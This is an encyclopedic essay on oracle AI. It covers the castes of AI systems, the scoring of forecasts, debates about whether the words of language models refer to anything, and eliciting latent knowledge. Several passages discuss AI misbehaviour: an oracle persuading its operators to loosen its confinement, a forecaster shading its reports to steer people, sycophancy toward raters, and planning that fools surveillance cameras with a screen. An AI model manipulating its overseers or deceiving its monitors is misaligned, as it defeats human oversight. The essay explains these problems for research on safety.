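# Oracle AI: the limits of question-answering systems and the role of the people who use their answers

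## What is an oracle AI?

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system designed to affect the world only through its answers to questions. A doctor might ask one how many patients on a ward will recover, read the answer and decide on the treatment herself. The system would not prescribe anything, order anything or speak to the patients. Writers on the risks of very capable AI have often returned to the idea since the 2000s because it seems to offer the knowledge of such a system without giving it the power to act.

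The word "intended" matters in that definition because any physical machine also affects the world in ways other than through its answers. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a spinning hard drive exerts gravity on things outside the room. It moves them only tiny distances, but small disturbances can grow into large ones. The definition therefore covers what the designers want the system to do and which channels they give it, but doesn't rule out other effects.

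Being an oracle and being "boxed", or sealed off behind physical and software barriers, are separate properties, though people often confuse them. A question-answering website open to anyone could be an unboxed oracle, while a robot in a locked laboratory is boxed but isn't an oracle. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that writers sometimes treat the study of oracles and the study of boxed oracles as the same subject. The word also has an older, unrelated meaning in the theory of computation, where an oracle is an imaginary black box that instantly solves some class of problem, even one that no program could solve.

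### Genies, sovereigns and tools

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced AIs into types he called castes. Katja Grace summarised the scheme for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be open-ended and long-range.

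Staff on the hospital ward could ask an oracle which dose suits a patient. They could tell a genie to treat the patient, and it would obtain and administer the drug. A sovereign would run the ward with the standing aim of keeping people healthy, and would work out for itself what that required each day.

Bostrom's remaining caste, the tool, overlaps with the others. A tool is a system that is not an agent, and an agent here means a system that chooses its outputs for the effects they will have. An oracle could be either. Bostrom's example of an existing oracle is the pocket calculator, which far outperforms people in its narrow field. It is a tool, because it doesn't choose its answers to influence the user. But an oracle could also be an agent that is only allowed to give answers, and it might well choose an answer because of what the reader would do next.

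Grace suggested two scales for distinguishing oracles, tools and genies: how far a system acts on its own preferences, and how much say people continue to have in what it does. She classed an oracle as a kind of tool if it has no preferences of its own, and as a tightly constrained kind of genie if it does. Arbital classes all oracles as genies. Two people who both favour "building an oracle" may therefore have different machines in mind. Yudkowsky denied that a powerful oracle could work without any goals.

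The castes also overlap. Bostrom thought that each could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle and a person who carries out every instruction it prints together act as a genie. He thought a genie looked more dangerous than an oracle, and that anyone who planned to contain a genie tightly might do better to limit its access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead. Yet he didn't think the castes had an obvious order of safety. An oracle that works as its designers hoped will still answer whoever controls it, and that person may want something terrible.

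### Where the idea came from

The name "oracle AI" seems to come from Nick Bostrom. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, credits him without qualification, while the EA Forum's *Oracle AI* describes the name as "apparently first suggested by Nick Bostrom".

*Re: Passive AI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list that appears to date from December 2005, contains an early description of an oracle AI. Its writer imagined telling the system to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. The writer contrasted this limited job with the far more ambitious goal of having an AI remake the world according to humanity's considered wishes. If someone could find safe rules to prevent the cruder disasters, such as a machine converting the universe into computer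 hardware to improve its answer, people could ask the oracle for cancer drugs or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI.

By 2008 the proposal was familiar enough for Yudkowsky to complain that people kept reinventing it. A commenter on his essay wrote that Bostrom thought the concept might be important, and described returning to it every year or so to ask how much safety it would provide. In a written exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell gave what is probably the most natural argument for feasibility. He argued that if engineers can build a computer that calculates what the world would look like after each possible action, they can have it report the result instead of acting on it, and he saw no reason why that should be impossible.

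The first long academic treatment came the next year, in the journal *Minds and Machines*. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They reviewed ways to control one, including physical barriers and methods that shape the system's motivation. They also discussed the difficulty of programming an oracle to answer questions and do nothing else, how operators might check its accuracy, and the operators' own weaknesses, since a clever system might talk them into giving it more freedom.

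They concluded in the abstract that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". LessWrong's entry reports this as oracles "probably being safer", which is slightly stronger. The weaker wording suits the evidence, because they were analysing proposals for a machine that nobody had built. They could identify weaknesses in each method of control, but not measure how often any of them would matter.

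In *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) began from most people's intuition that superintelligent genies and sovereigns are obviously dangerous, while oracles seem benign by comparison. He noted that even on this view, an oracle's owners could use its answers selfishly or destructively, and some answers might be dangerous in themselves.

### Predictors, question-answerers and advisors

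"Answering questions" covers more than one activity. Luke Muehlhauser, working from an old draft by Daniel Dewey, published a taxonomy that LessWrong's entry summarises. It first separates oracles that pursue goals from systems that only compute answers. Muehlhauser called the second group "oracular non-AIs" because he reserved the term AI for systems with goals. He then divided the oracular non-AIs by what they compute.

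A predictor takes a body of data and returns probabilities for future data. In medicine, it could predict how many of a group of patients will recover. A question-answerer takes the data together with a question, such as whether a treatment works. An advisor takes the data and computes what we should do.

A doctor might ask all three questions about the same drug, but each needs different information. Suppose that 70 of the last 100 patients who took the drug recovered. If the next patients resemble them, a predictor needs little more than that to put the chance of recovery at 70%. Whether the drug works depends on how many of the same patients would have recovered without it. If 70 would have, the drug did not increase recoveries. Even if it raises recoveries from 60 to 70 in every hundred, whether to prescribe it still depends on its side effects, its price and what the particular patient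 cares about.

In Muehlhauser's taxonomy, building an advisor is as hard as building an AI that shares human values, because good advice depends on some account of what is good for the people who receive it. The categories overlap, since a user can also type "what should we do?" into a question-answerer. It may be better to read the taxonomy as a classification of questions than of machines, because a single system can receive all three kinds.

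### Learning from cases and scoring the answers

The predictor's 70% came from records, and its reliability depends on which records were used. A system's training distribution is the range and frequency of cases it learned from. If a hospital's files cover ten thousand adults and forty children, both groups are in the training distribution, but whatever the system learned specifically about children is based on forty cases. If the files include no pregnant patients, the system has to answer questions about pregnancy by analogy with people who were not pregnant.

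If a system gives a patient a 70% chance of recovery, neither outcome shows that the estimate was wrong, so judging the system's probabilities requires many predictions. A system is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Anyone can check this by collecting all the events the system gave a 70% chance and counting how many happened.

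Calibration is always relative to a particular set of occasions. A weather forecaster who is well calibrated in Bergen may be poorly calibrated in Cairo. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who announces "70%" every morning without checking the weather is perfectly calibrated.

Trainers therefore want a score that also favours telling wet days from dry ones, and that gives the forecaster no reason to shade the number. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's real expectation earns the best expected score. The squared error is the standard example. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, take the difference between the report and the outcome, and square it; lower is better. If the chance of rain is 70% and the forecaster reports a number q, the average cost is

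0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q².

For a report of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A report of 1, meaning that rain is certain, has a penalty of 0 on wet days and 1 on dry days, which averages 0.30. The formula for the average penalty rearranges to 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², where q is the report, so any report other than 0.7 increases it.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the plain difference between the forecast and the outcome, instead of the squared difference. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability would then receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, and so does best by exaggerating.

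The squared error also gives a worse score to the lazy forecaster who says "70%" every day than to a better-informed one, even though both are calibrated. Suppose half the days in the town have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart and reports 0.9 and 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.09 on the first kind of day and 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.17. The lazy forecaster averages 0.21.

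Scoring also helps distinguish an agent from a mere estimator. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% might announce 90% because he wants people to carry umbrellas. He has chosen his report for its effect, and this raises his average squared error from 0.21 to 0.25. A system whose developers adjust it only to lower this error has no comparable pressure to manage people's behaviour, at least as long as its reports don't affect the outcome. That condition holds for rain but may not hold for share prices or elections, because people may act on the forecasts.

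### How far chatbots fit the definition

Current chatbots partly fit the definition. They answer questions, and the first stage of their training looks a lot like building a predictor. Developers have a model repeatedly predict the next fragment of an enormous body of text, and penalize it according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next fragment. This penalty is also a proper scoring rule. The training distribution at this stage is the text people happened to write, weighted by how often they wrote it.

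In a common further stage of training, developers show people several answers to the same request, ask which they prefer, and train the model to give more answers of that kind. Human approval is not a proper scoring rule, because raters who like confidence can prefer "it will rain" to "70%" even when 70% is the better estimate. This stage makes chatbots far more useful and probably removes many bad answers, but it also makes a model's answers depend partly on how much people liked earlier ones.

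Many chatbots now also use tools to search the web, run programs, edit files and send messages. They usually do this through a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and may turn its answers into actions. Suppose a model replies "increase the dose to 20 milligrams". The system is close to an oracle if the reply appears on a doctor's screen, but closer to a genie if a scaffold passes the reply to the machine that dispenses the drug, even though the model is the same. Whether a system counts as an oracle therefore depends on the setup around the model as well as on the model itself.

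Even when such a system only answers questions, it isn't obvious how much its answers can mean or reveal, because it learned from a limited body of data and has no other access to the facts about drugs, patients and weather. Its answers reach the world through a human intermediary, a person who asks the question, interprets the answer or decides what to do with it. It is unclear whether she changes what the system contributes or only passes it on.

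## Can words learned from text refer to things in the world?

Suppose a chatbot prints the sentence "Penicillin cures influenza". Asking whether that sentence is meaningful might mean asking whether the word "penicillin" refers to the actual drug, whether the chatbot understands what it printed, or whether the sentence is true. These questions can have different answers. A patient who misheard his doctor and repeats the sentence is wrong, because a virus causes influenza and penicillin only works against bacteria. But he is wrong about penicillin, so his word must refer to the drug, even if he understands almost nothing about it.

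Philosophers call the link between a word and what it picks out "reference". It matters for an oracle because an answer that isn't about anything can't be right or wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models can achieve reference, and take no position on whether the models understand anything. Survey questions have tended to be about understanding instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 poll of natural language processing researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Someone could accept that a model's words refer to things but deny that the model understands them, so the poll doesn't show how these researchers would have answered a question about reference.

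### The dictionary and the octopus

The psychologist Stevan Harnad made the classic case against reference in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He had in mind the AI programs of the time, which stored symbols and rearranged them by explicit rules. Such a program responds only to the shapes of its symbols. Harnad compared it to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where looking up one string of characters just leads to more strings. An adult might still manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, because she can draw on her first language and her experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, who would have nothing to draw on.

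He argued that the program has access only to symbols and to rules for handling them, and that following the rules leads only from symbols to other symbols. He concluded that nothing in the program ties any symbol to the world, and that whatever meaning people find in its output comes from the people themselves. Harnad proposed to solve this by starting from the senses. A system would learn to detect the features that separate horses from other animals, attach the name "horse" to whatever has them, and build further words from names it had already grounded this way.

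Language models don't quite fit this description, because they convert pieces of text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training adjusts a model's internal settings until it predicts text well. But as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, replacing symbols with numbers doesn't obviously help if the numbers only record which pieces of text tend to occur together.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to these models with a story. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place.

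The octopus handles small talk well, since it only has to produce messages like the ones it has intercepted. Then the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies with the sort of praise that followed similar messages. When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller thought she made sense of its earlier replies only because she assumed a person had sent them.

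Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker wants to communicate. They argue that training on text supplies only form, so no amount of it will teach a model the other side of the relation. They compare this with training a model on Java programs without showing it what any program does when it runs, and then asking it to run one.

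The story also contains a prediction that the octopus will eventually give itself away, which has held up poorly. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gave Bender and Koller useless advice about the bear. By 2023, language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observed. In their version of the story, the islanders never notice the switch. The argument about learning still applies to this version, because the octopus has never encountered the things the words refer to, such as coconuts.

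Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained only on text. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with something else. They also granted that public Java code contains tests listing the correct output for given inputs, which would give a suitably equipped learner a partial view of what programs do. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings, so the argument doesn't apply to chatbots in its pure form.

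### Words with a history

One reply is that people often refer to things they have never come across. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins with ants at a picnic whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

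Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that one sentence in a short article. His only substantial belief about Peano is false, and it describes Gödel. Luke's "Peano" still plainly refers to Peano, though it would refer to Gödel if a speaker's beliefs determined what his words referred to. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that it refers to Peano because Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

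Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that facts outside the speaker's head help determine what a word refers to. In Saul Kripke's account, someone first gives a thing its name, and each later speaker learns the name from an earlier one. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but their words referred to different liquids. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" still refers to elms, partly because they leave the distinction to experts.

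"Penicillin" works the same way. Alexander Fleming named the substance in 1929, and most people who use the word today couldn't tell the drug from other white powders. On the externalist view, a language model's training text contains uses of the word by people with a connection to the drug, and the model's use may inherit that connection. Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. They expect most people would say that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano.

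They don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense, which they leave open. The example of Izzy can't settle the question, because he has a human mind, and that may be why we so readily count him as a member.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that a speaker can refer to things she knows nothing about, but argue that she still needs the right intention. Kripke himself required this, noting that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Intentions also settle which of several meanings a word has. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would judge that she said something false,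 even if everyone listening took her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such intention, so if it produced the same sentence, there would be no fact about which kind of bat the sentence concerned.

Part of their evidence is that training teaches a model only to predict pieces of text. They also say that the letters b-a-t produce the same vector whether the writer meant the animal or the club. This is true of the starting vector, but it is a weak argument about the model as a whole, because the model then adjusts that vector to fit the surrounding words. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, gives the example of models that distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. A model's internal vectors can therefore differ between the two kinds of bat.

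It is harder to say whether such a difference could amount to an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen think reference must require only a very minimal intention, since small children refer to things without any thought of belonging to a linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also allow intentions that a speaker couldn't put into words, but they require that her thought about bats explain her use of the word. Neither side has a test for whether a model meets the requirement.

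*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models avoid Harnad's problem rather than solve it, because they use text that people have already grounded. An externalist can mostly agree, since nearly everyone who uses the word "penicillin" also relies on other people to connect it to the drug. Rhee accepts that models borrow words in this way, but thinks the history connecting a word to a thing doesn't explain how a model uses the word appropriately from one sentence to the next. In his account, training turns the many ways people describe a thing, distinguish it from other things and correct each other about it into numerical relations inside the model. He calls the result derivative reference, and he denies that models refer as humans do.

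### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that words get their meaning from reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine could exist. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, because what makes it a stamp is roughly that you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in conceptual role, which is the set of relations a concept has with other concepts, such as the relations between a stamp and payment or delivery. Reference is part of that role for only some words.

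If this is right, the octopus may know a lot about coconuts. It could know that they grow on trees and that people eat them, even though it doesn't know what they look like. Text contains such relations because the people who wrote it had the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering these relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

Some experiments support the idea that text carries this structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe work by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave language models several colour words with their RGB codes, the three numbers that tell a screen how much red, green and blue to display. GPT-3 then produced good codes for colour words not in the examples. It also learned to apply words such as "left" and "north" to positions in small grids made of text characters, even after the experimenters rotated the grids. Lists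 of colour codes are common online, so some of the colour answers may have been in GPT-3's training data, but it is harder to explain the rotated-grid results that way.

In both tasks, though, the models needed a few examples to match their words to the codes or the grid. Relations alone don't always determine the match. If you turn a colour wheel halfway round, every colour moves, but the distances between the colours stay the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, so something besides coherence has to make one of them a network about our world.

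Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar difficulty even for the word "and", which seems to need no reference. An electronic circuit that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high follows the same pattern as "and" without expressing any thought. Conceptual role looks more promising as an account of what it takes to understand a word than of what determines its reference.

### Images and sensor data

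If the problem is learning from text alone, adding cameras and sensors seems like the obvious solution. Harnad thought so in 1990, and *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) still distinguishes direct grounding through the senses from indirect grounding through words. Bender and Koller also allow that a model could learn some meaning from text together with photographs, if something links the two.

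Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensory data is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine millions of people with brain implants that record everything they see, hear and do from birth. Engineers train a model on the recordings by having it predict the next few seconds from the seconds before. This model would connect the word "dog" with the sight and sound of dogs in great detail. But it would have no more direct contact with dogs than a language model has, because both learn from records that people produced. Connecting a word to an image links two representations without explaining what makes the image represent a dog. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that such recordings would carry far more information about the world than text does.

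On their account, a system's internal state represents something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. And some process of selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information. This history makes error possible. Cells in the visual cortex that evolved to detect edges make a mistake when they fire and there is no edge, whereas smoke without fire is not a mistake, because smoke has no such function.

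A text-only model could in principle meet both conditions, and training on images doesn't guarantee that a model will meet them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the best candidates are language models that developers have adjusted using human feedback. Where the raters reward accurate answers, training selects for accuracy as well as for probable text.

Recent experiments have begun to show how a model connects words with its other inputs. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces these connections mostly to a model's middle layers, where components called attention heads gather information about the surroundings to help predict the next word. The same process appeared in dialogues that combined text with other kinds of input, and in two different network designs, but not in an older design, the unidirectional LSTM.

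This is good evidence that such models do more than match words with words, but it doesn't settle whether their words refer to things in the world. Information about the surroundings also reaches the models as data, so someone who doubts that the words refer can also ask what makes the data refer.

### Does the reader supply the meaning?

Harnad drew much of his problem from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room with a set of rules for answering Chinese messages. Searle knew no Chinese, but by matching the shapes of the symbols he could return replies that a Chinese speaker would accept. The symbols would have meaning only for the people outside. Harnad called this kind of meaning "parasitic", like that of the symbols in a book.

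Philosophers describe this contrast in terms of intentionality, the property of being about something. A thought about penicillin has original intentionality if it is about penicillin without anyone having to interpret it. The word "penicillin" on a label has derived intentionality, because its meaning depends on what people think and intend. Searle held that minds have original intentionality and computer programs have at most the derived kind. Daniel Dennett denied that anything has original intentionality. He held that human thoughts are about things because of the functions natural selection gave our brains, much as a machine's parts have the functions its designers gave them.

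Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition resembles Dennett's view in that it also allows a history of selection to give states their meaning. They nonetheless call this meaning underived, so part of the dispute is about labels. The substantive disagreement is over whether training can give a program's states a function of their own, or whether those states have only the function that users assign them.

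Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree with Searle, but explain why a chatbot's answers seem meaningful anyway. Suppose a reader asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal that can. The reader assumes that "bat" means the animal because the reply is relevant and informative only if it does. She is pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz" meaning, and they think people can gain real knowledge from it.

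Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy keeps its meaning only because the copier preserves what the author wrote, which a language model doesn't do. They then imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If everything else about the training text stayed the same, a model would end up with the same internal settings and print the same words, so they conclude that its output isn't sensitive to meaning.

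An externalist can answer that the two models would be like the people of Earth and Twin Earth, who are alike on the inside but refer to different things because their words have different histories. The example counts against the idea that a model could work out what its words mean from its internal states alone, but it doesn't show that the words have no reference.

The idea that readers supply all the meaning also implies that a reader who took the chatbot to be discussing cricket bats wouldn't, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it, because there was nothing to misunderstand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this, though they can still call it a poor reading, since it would leave her with a false belief. But on their view, someone who misreads a printed dose has only made a poor choice of interpretation, which many people will find hard to believe.

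### A sentence and a bare number

A number is a much simpler kind of answer than "Penicillin cures influenza." An oracle for a ward of a hundred patients might print one number each morning. In the evening a nurse records how many patients have recovered, and a training program adjusts the oracle to reduce the squared difference between the two numbers. Today the oracle prints 70. Some designs for safe oracles rely on numerical answers like this, including the counterfactual oracle, whose operators score it only when nobody has read its answer.

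An externalist has good reason to say that the chatbot's sentence is about penicillin, because of the word's history. The numeral "70" also has a history, but that only makes it refer to the number seventy, and doesn't determine whether it is a number of recovered patients, degrees or euros. The people who set up the scoring decided that when they chose what the nurse would record. Their choice resembles the original naming in Kripke's theory, except that it attaches an output to a measurement instead of a word to a thing.

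Conceptual role also accounts for the sentence better than for the number. "Penicillin" is related to "antibiotic", "infection" and "prescription", while a lone number has hardly any relations to other concepts. The same arithmetic that produced it could forecast how many of a hundred trains will arrive on time.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions reverse the order. The oracle's number carries information about recoveries if its inputs do, and training kept whichever settings brought it closer to the recorded count. The number therefore has the function of matching that count, and it is off by six if only 64 patients recover. The chatbot's sentence is a less certain case. If training selected only for likely text, the model's internal states may represent what people write about penicillin instead of what penicillin does, and this difference affects whether its answers are true.

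Part of the octopus argument also doesn't apply to the number, since the system that produced it was trained on something besides text. A short causal path links the patients to the nurse's record, and the nurse can check the record by going back to the patients. That is a reply to Harnad, who might object that the record is just one more symbol. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would presumably say that the number, like the sentence, has no meaning until somebody reads it.

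That is harder to maintain once the reader can be wrong about what the number measures. Suppose the nurse actually records how many patients leave the ward, including those who move to intensive care, and nobody tells the doctor. She reads 70 as a forecast of recoveries, but the oracle was trained to predict departures. Her reading doesn't change what the oracle was forecasting, and she could discover her mistake by looking at the nurse's records. The oracle doesn't need to understand anything for this to be true, since a formula with three terms could make the same forecast. But although a doctor who speaks English can tell what the sentence is about by reading it, she also needs to know how the hospital scored the number to tell what it is about.

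## Does the system report what is true or what its data would say?

The ward's oracle forecast departures because the nurse recorded departures. With more training, its forecasts would have matched her record more closely, but they wouldn't have come any closer to the number of patients who recovered.

### The world and the camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the data of such systems to the output of a camera. A system that predicts a camera's pictures needs some model of the world, because events in the world cause the pictures. It also needs a model of the camera, including where it points and what could block its view. Many parts of the world never appear in the pictures but can still matter to the prediction. For example, the wall the camera hangs on might fall down.

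In this sense, a "camera" is any process that turns the world into data. For a language model, that process has many steps. People write online about some of what happens, software collects some of the pages, filters remove part of the collection, and a program cuts the rest into fragments. The model predicts the fragments that result. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if something could never have got into the training data, users have no way to get it out of the model.

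The way the data is collected also limits what users can tell the model. A user who types the opening of a document is asking, in effect, what would come next if this text turned up in the data. A good predictor infers what kinds of world would probably have produced the text, then uses that to predict the continuation. It can also infer things about the past. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably already there today.

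Hubinger and colleagues use the term "observation conditional" for a condition on what the data would show, rather than on what is true. An example is "the camera shows a diamond in the vault," as opposed to "there is a diamond in the vault." Users can impose only observation conditionals, but they can get closer to conditioning on a fact by choosing observations that would be unlikely unless the fact were true.

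Getting a system to report what is true, rather than what its data would say, is harder than it sounds. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading, after the Alignment Research Center, a research group, it wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution. The new heading made the model more likely to claim success, which is different from making it more likely to succeed. They tried each heading only once, and the model had also been trained on more than text prediction, so the example only illustrates the problem.

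One partial remedy is to label every training document with its date and web address. A user could then ask for a page at a newspaper's own address, since a page that only mentions the newspaper might be a parody. But the label is also part of the data, and somebody could have faked it or recorded it incorrectly.

### The diamond and the screen

The vault example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. A search program considers many such plans and picks one whose predicted footage people would like. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.

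Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage looks the same as it would if the diamond were still in the vault. The predictor can be exactly right about what the camera will show in both cases, but its output won't show whether the diamond has been stolen.

The two questions can have different answers, as an invented example shows. Over 1,000 nights, the diamond stays put on 950, a thief takes it in plain view on 40, and a thief uses the screen to hide the theft on 10. The camera therefore shows a diamond on 960 nights. A predictor that gives this picture a 96% chance every night is perfectly calibrated, although the diamond is there on only 95% of nights. When the camera shows a diamond, the chance that it is really there is 950 out of 960, or about 99%.

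The camera is therefore a good guide on ordinary nights. It is less reliable when a program searches for plans that produce good footage, because a plan that uses the screen scores as well as one that protects the diamond. If the search finds equal numbers of each, the camera will show a diamond every night, but the diamond will be there on only half of them.

Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it because a more capable system might find plans that fool all of them. They focus instead on what the predictor represents internally. A predictor that gets the footage right in the screen case must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal workings. Researchers use "latent knowledge" to mean what a system represents internally about the world, whether or not it appears in its answers, and "eliciting latent knowledge" to mean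 training the system to report it.

Christiano and colleagues first consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would train it on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in cases they can't follow.

This training could produce two kinds of reporter. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in the thief's bag. The "human simulator" reports what a person who watched the footage would believe. When the thief uses the screen, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still in the vault.

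The two reporters give the same answers in every training case where the person is right, so correct labels can't favour either one. Wrong labels favour the simulator, because it reproduces the person's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues argue that nothing in this method prevents training from producing the simulator, though they don't claim that it would.

### An impossibility result

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this worry. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world. A system that infers sunshine from temperature and rainfall can be honest and wrong. But they prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This could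 lead developers to reward true answers and expect honesty to follow.

One example is a system that learns to judge whether computer programs are correct. An engineer supplies the training labels, and every label is right. The system might learn to detect correct programs or to predict what the engineer would say. Nobody could tell which until it judged a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

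The theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. If the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform equally well in training, it may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of one that answers honestly. Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result: if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a system could learn, every system that earns the best possible score in all conditions is a simulator.

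The word "may" makes the first result weaker than the paper's title suggests. The result means we can't be certain that training will go right, but it doesn't give any probability that training will go wrong. Real training methods also favour some solutions that fit the data over others. Looking up the diamond's position might be simpler than simulating a person watching a video, and training might tend to find the simpler solution. Christiano and colleagues examined several ways of making training more likely to produce the translator and could describe cases in which each would fail, but they were looking for methods that work in the worst case, which is a very demanding standard.

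The theorem also covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the internal computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* takes this approach to try to separate cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts tampering or a fake diamond.

### What people write and what raters approve

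In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. If people on a health forum often write that penicillin cured their influenza, a good predictor will give that sentence a high probability on a page from the forum. The prediction is correct even though the sentence is false. The same model may give the opposite sentence a high probability on a page from a medical textbook. A user who wants the truth has to describe a document whose author would probably have got it right, and that description is another observation conditional.

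The later stage of training, on human ratings, probably corrects many of the medical errors the system learned from forums. But where raters can't recognise the truth, they may rate an answer that agrees with them above the right one. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter or agree with the user sycophancy. A model that predicts its raters' opinions is close to the human simulator.

Some experiments from 2026 suggest that a model that gives a false answer can also represent the true one. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were wrong because of a single change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. But the margin by which it favoured YES over NO tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid.

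The typical margin lay 4.64 standard deviations from the point where the answer would switch to NO. Four worked examples in the prompt reduced this gap to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, but left the ranking of the cases largely the same. The model therefore contained much of the necessary information even without the examples, but its YES or NO answers didn't reflect it.

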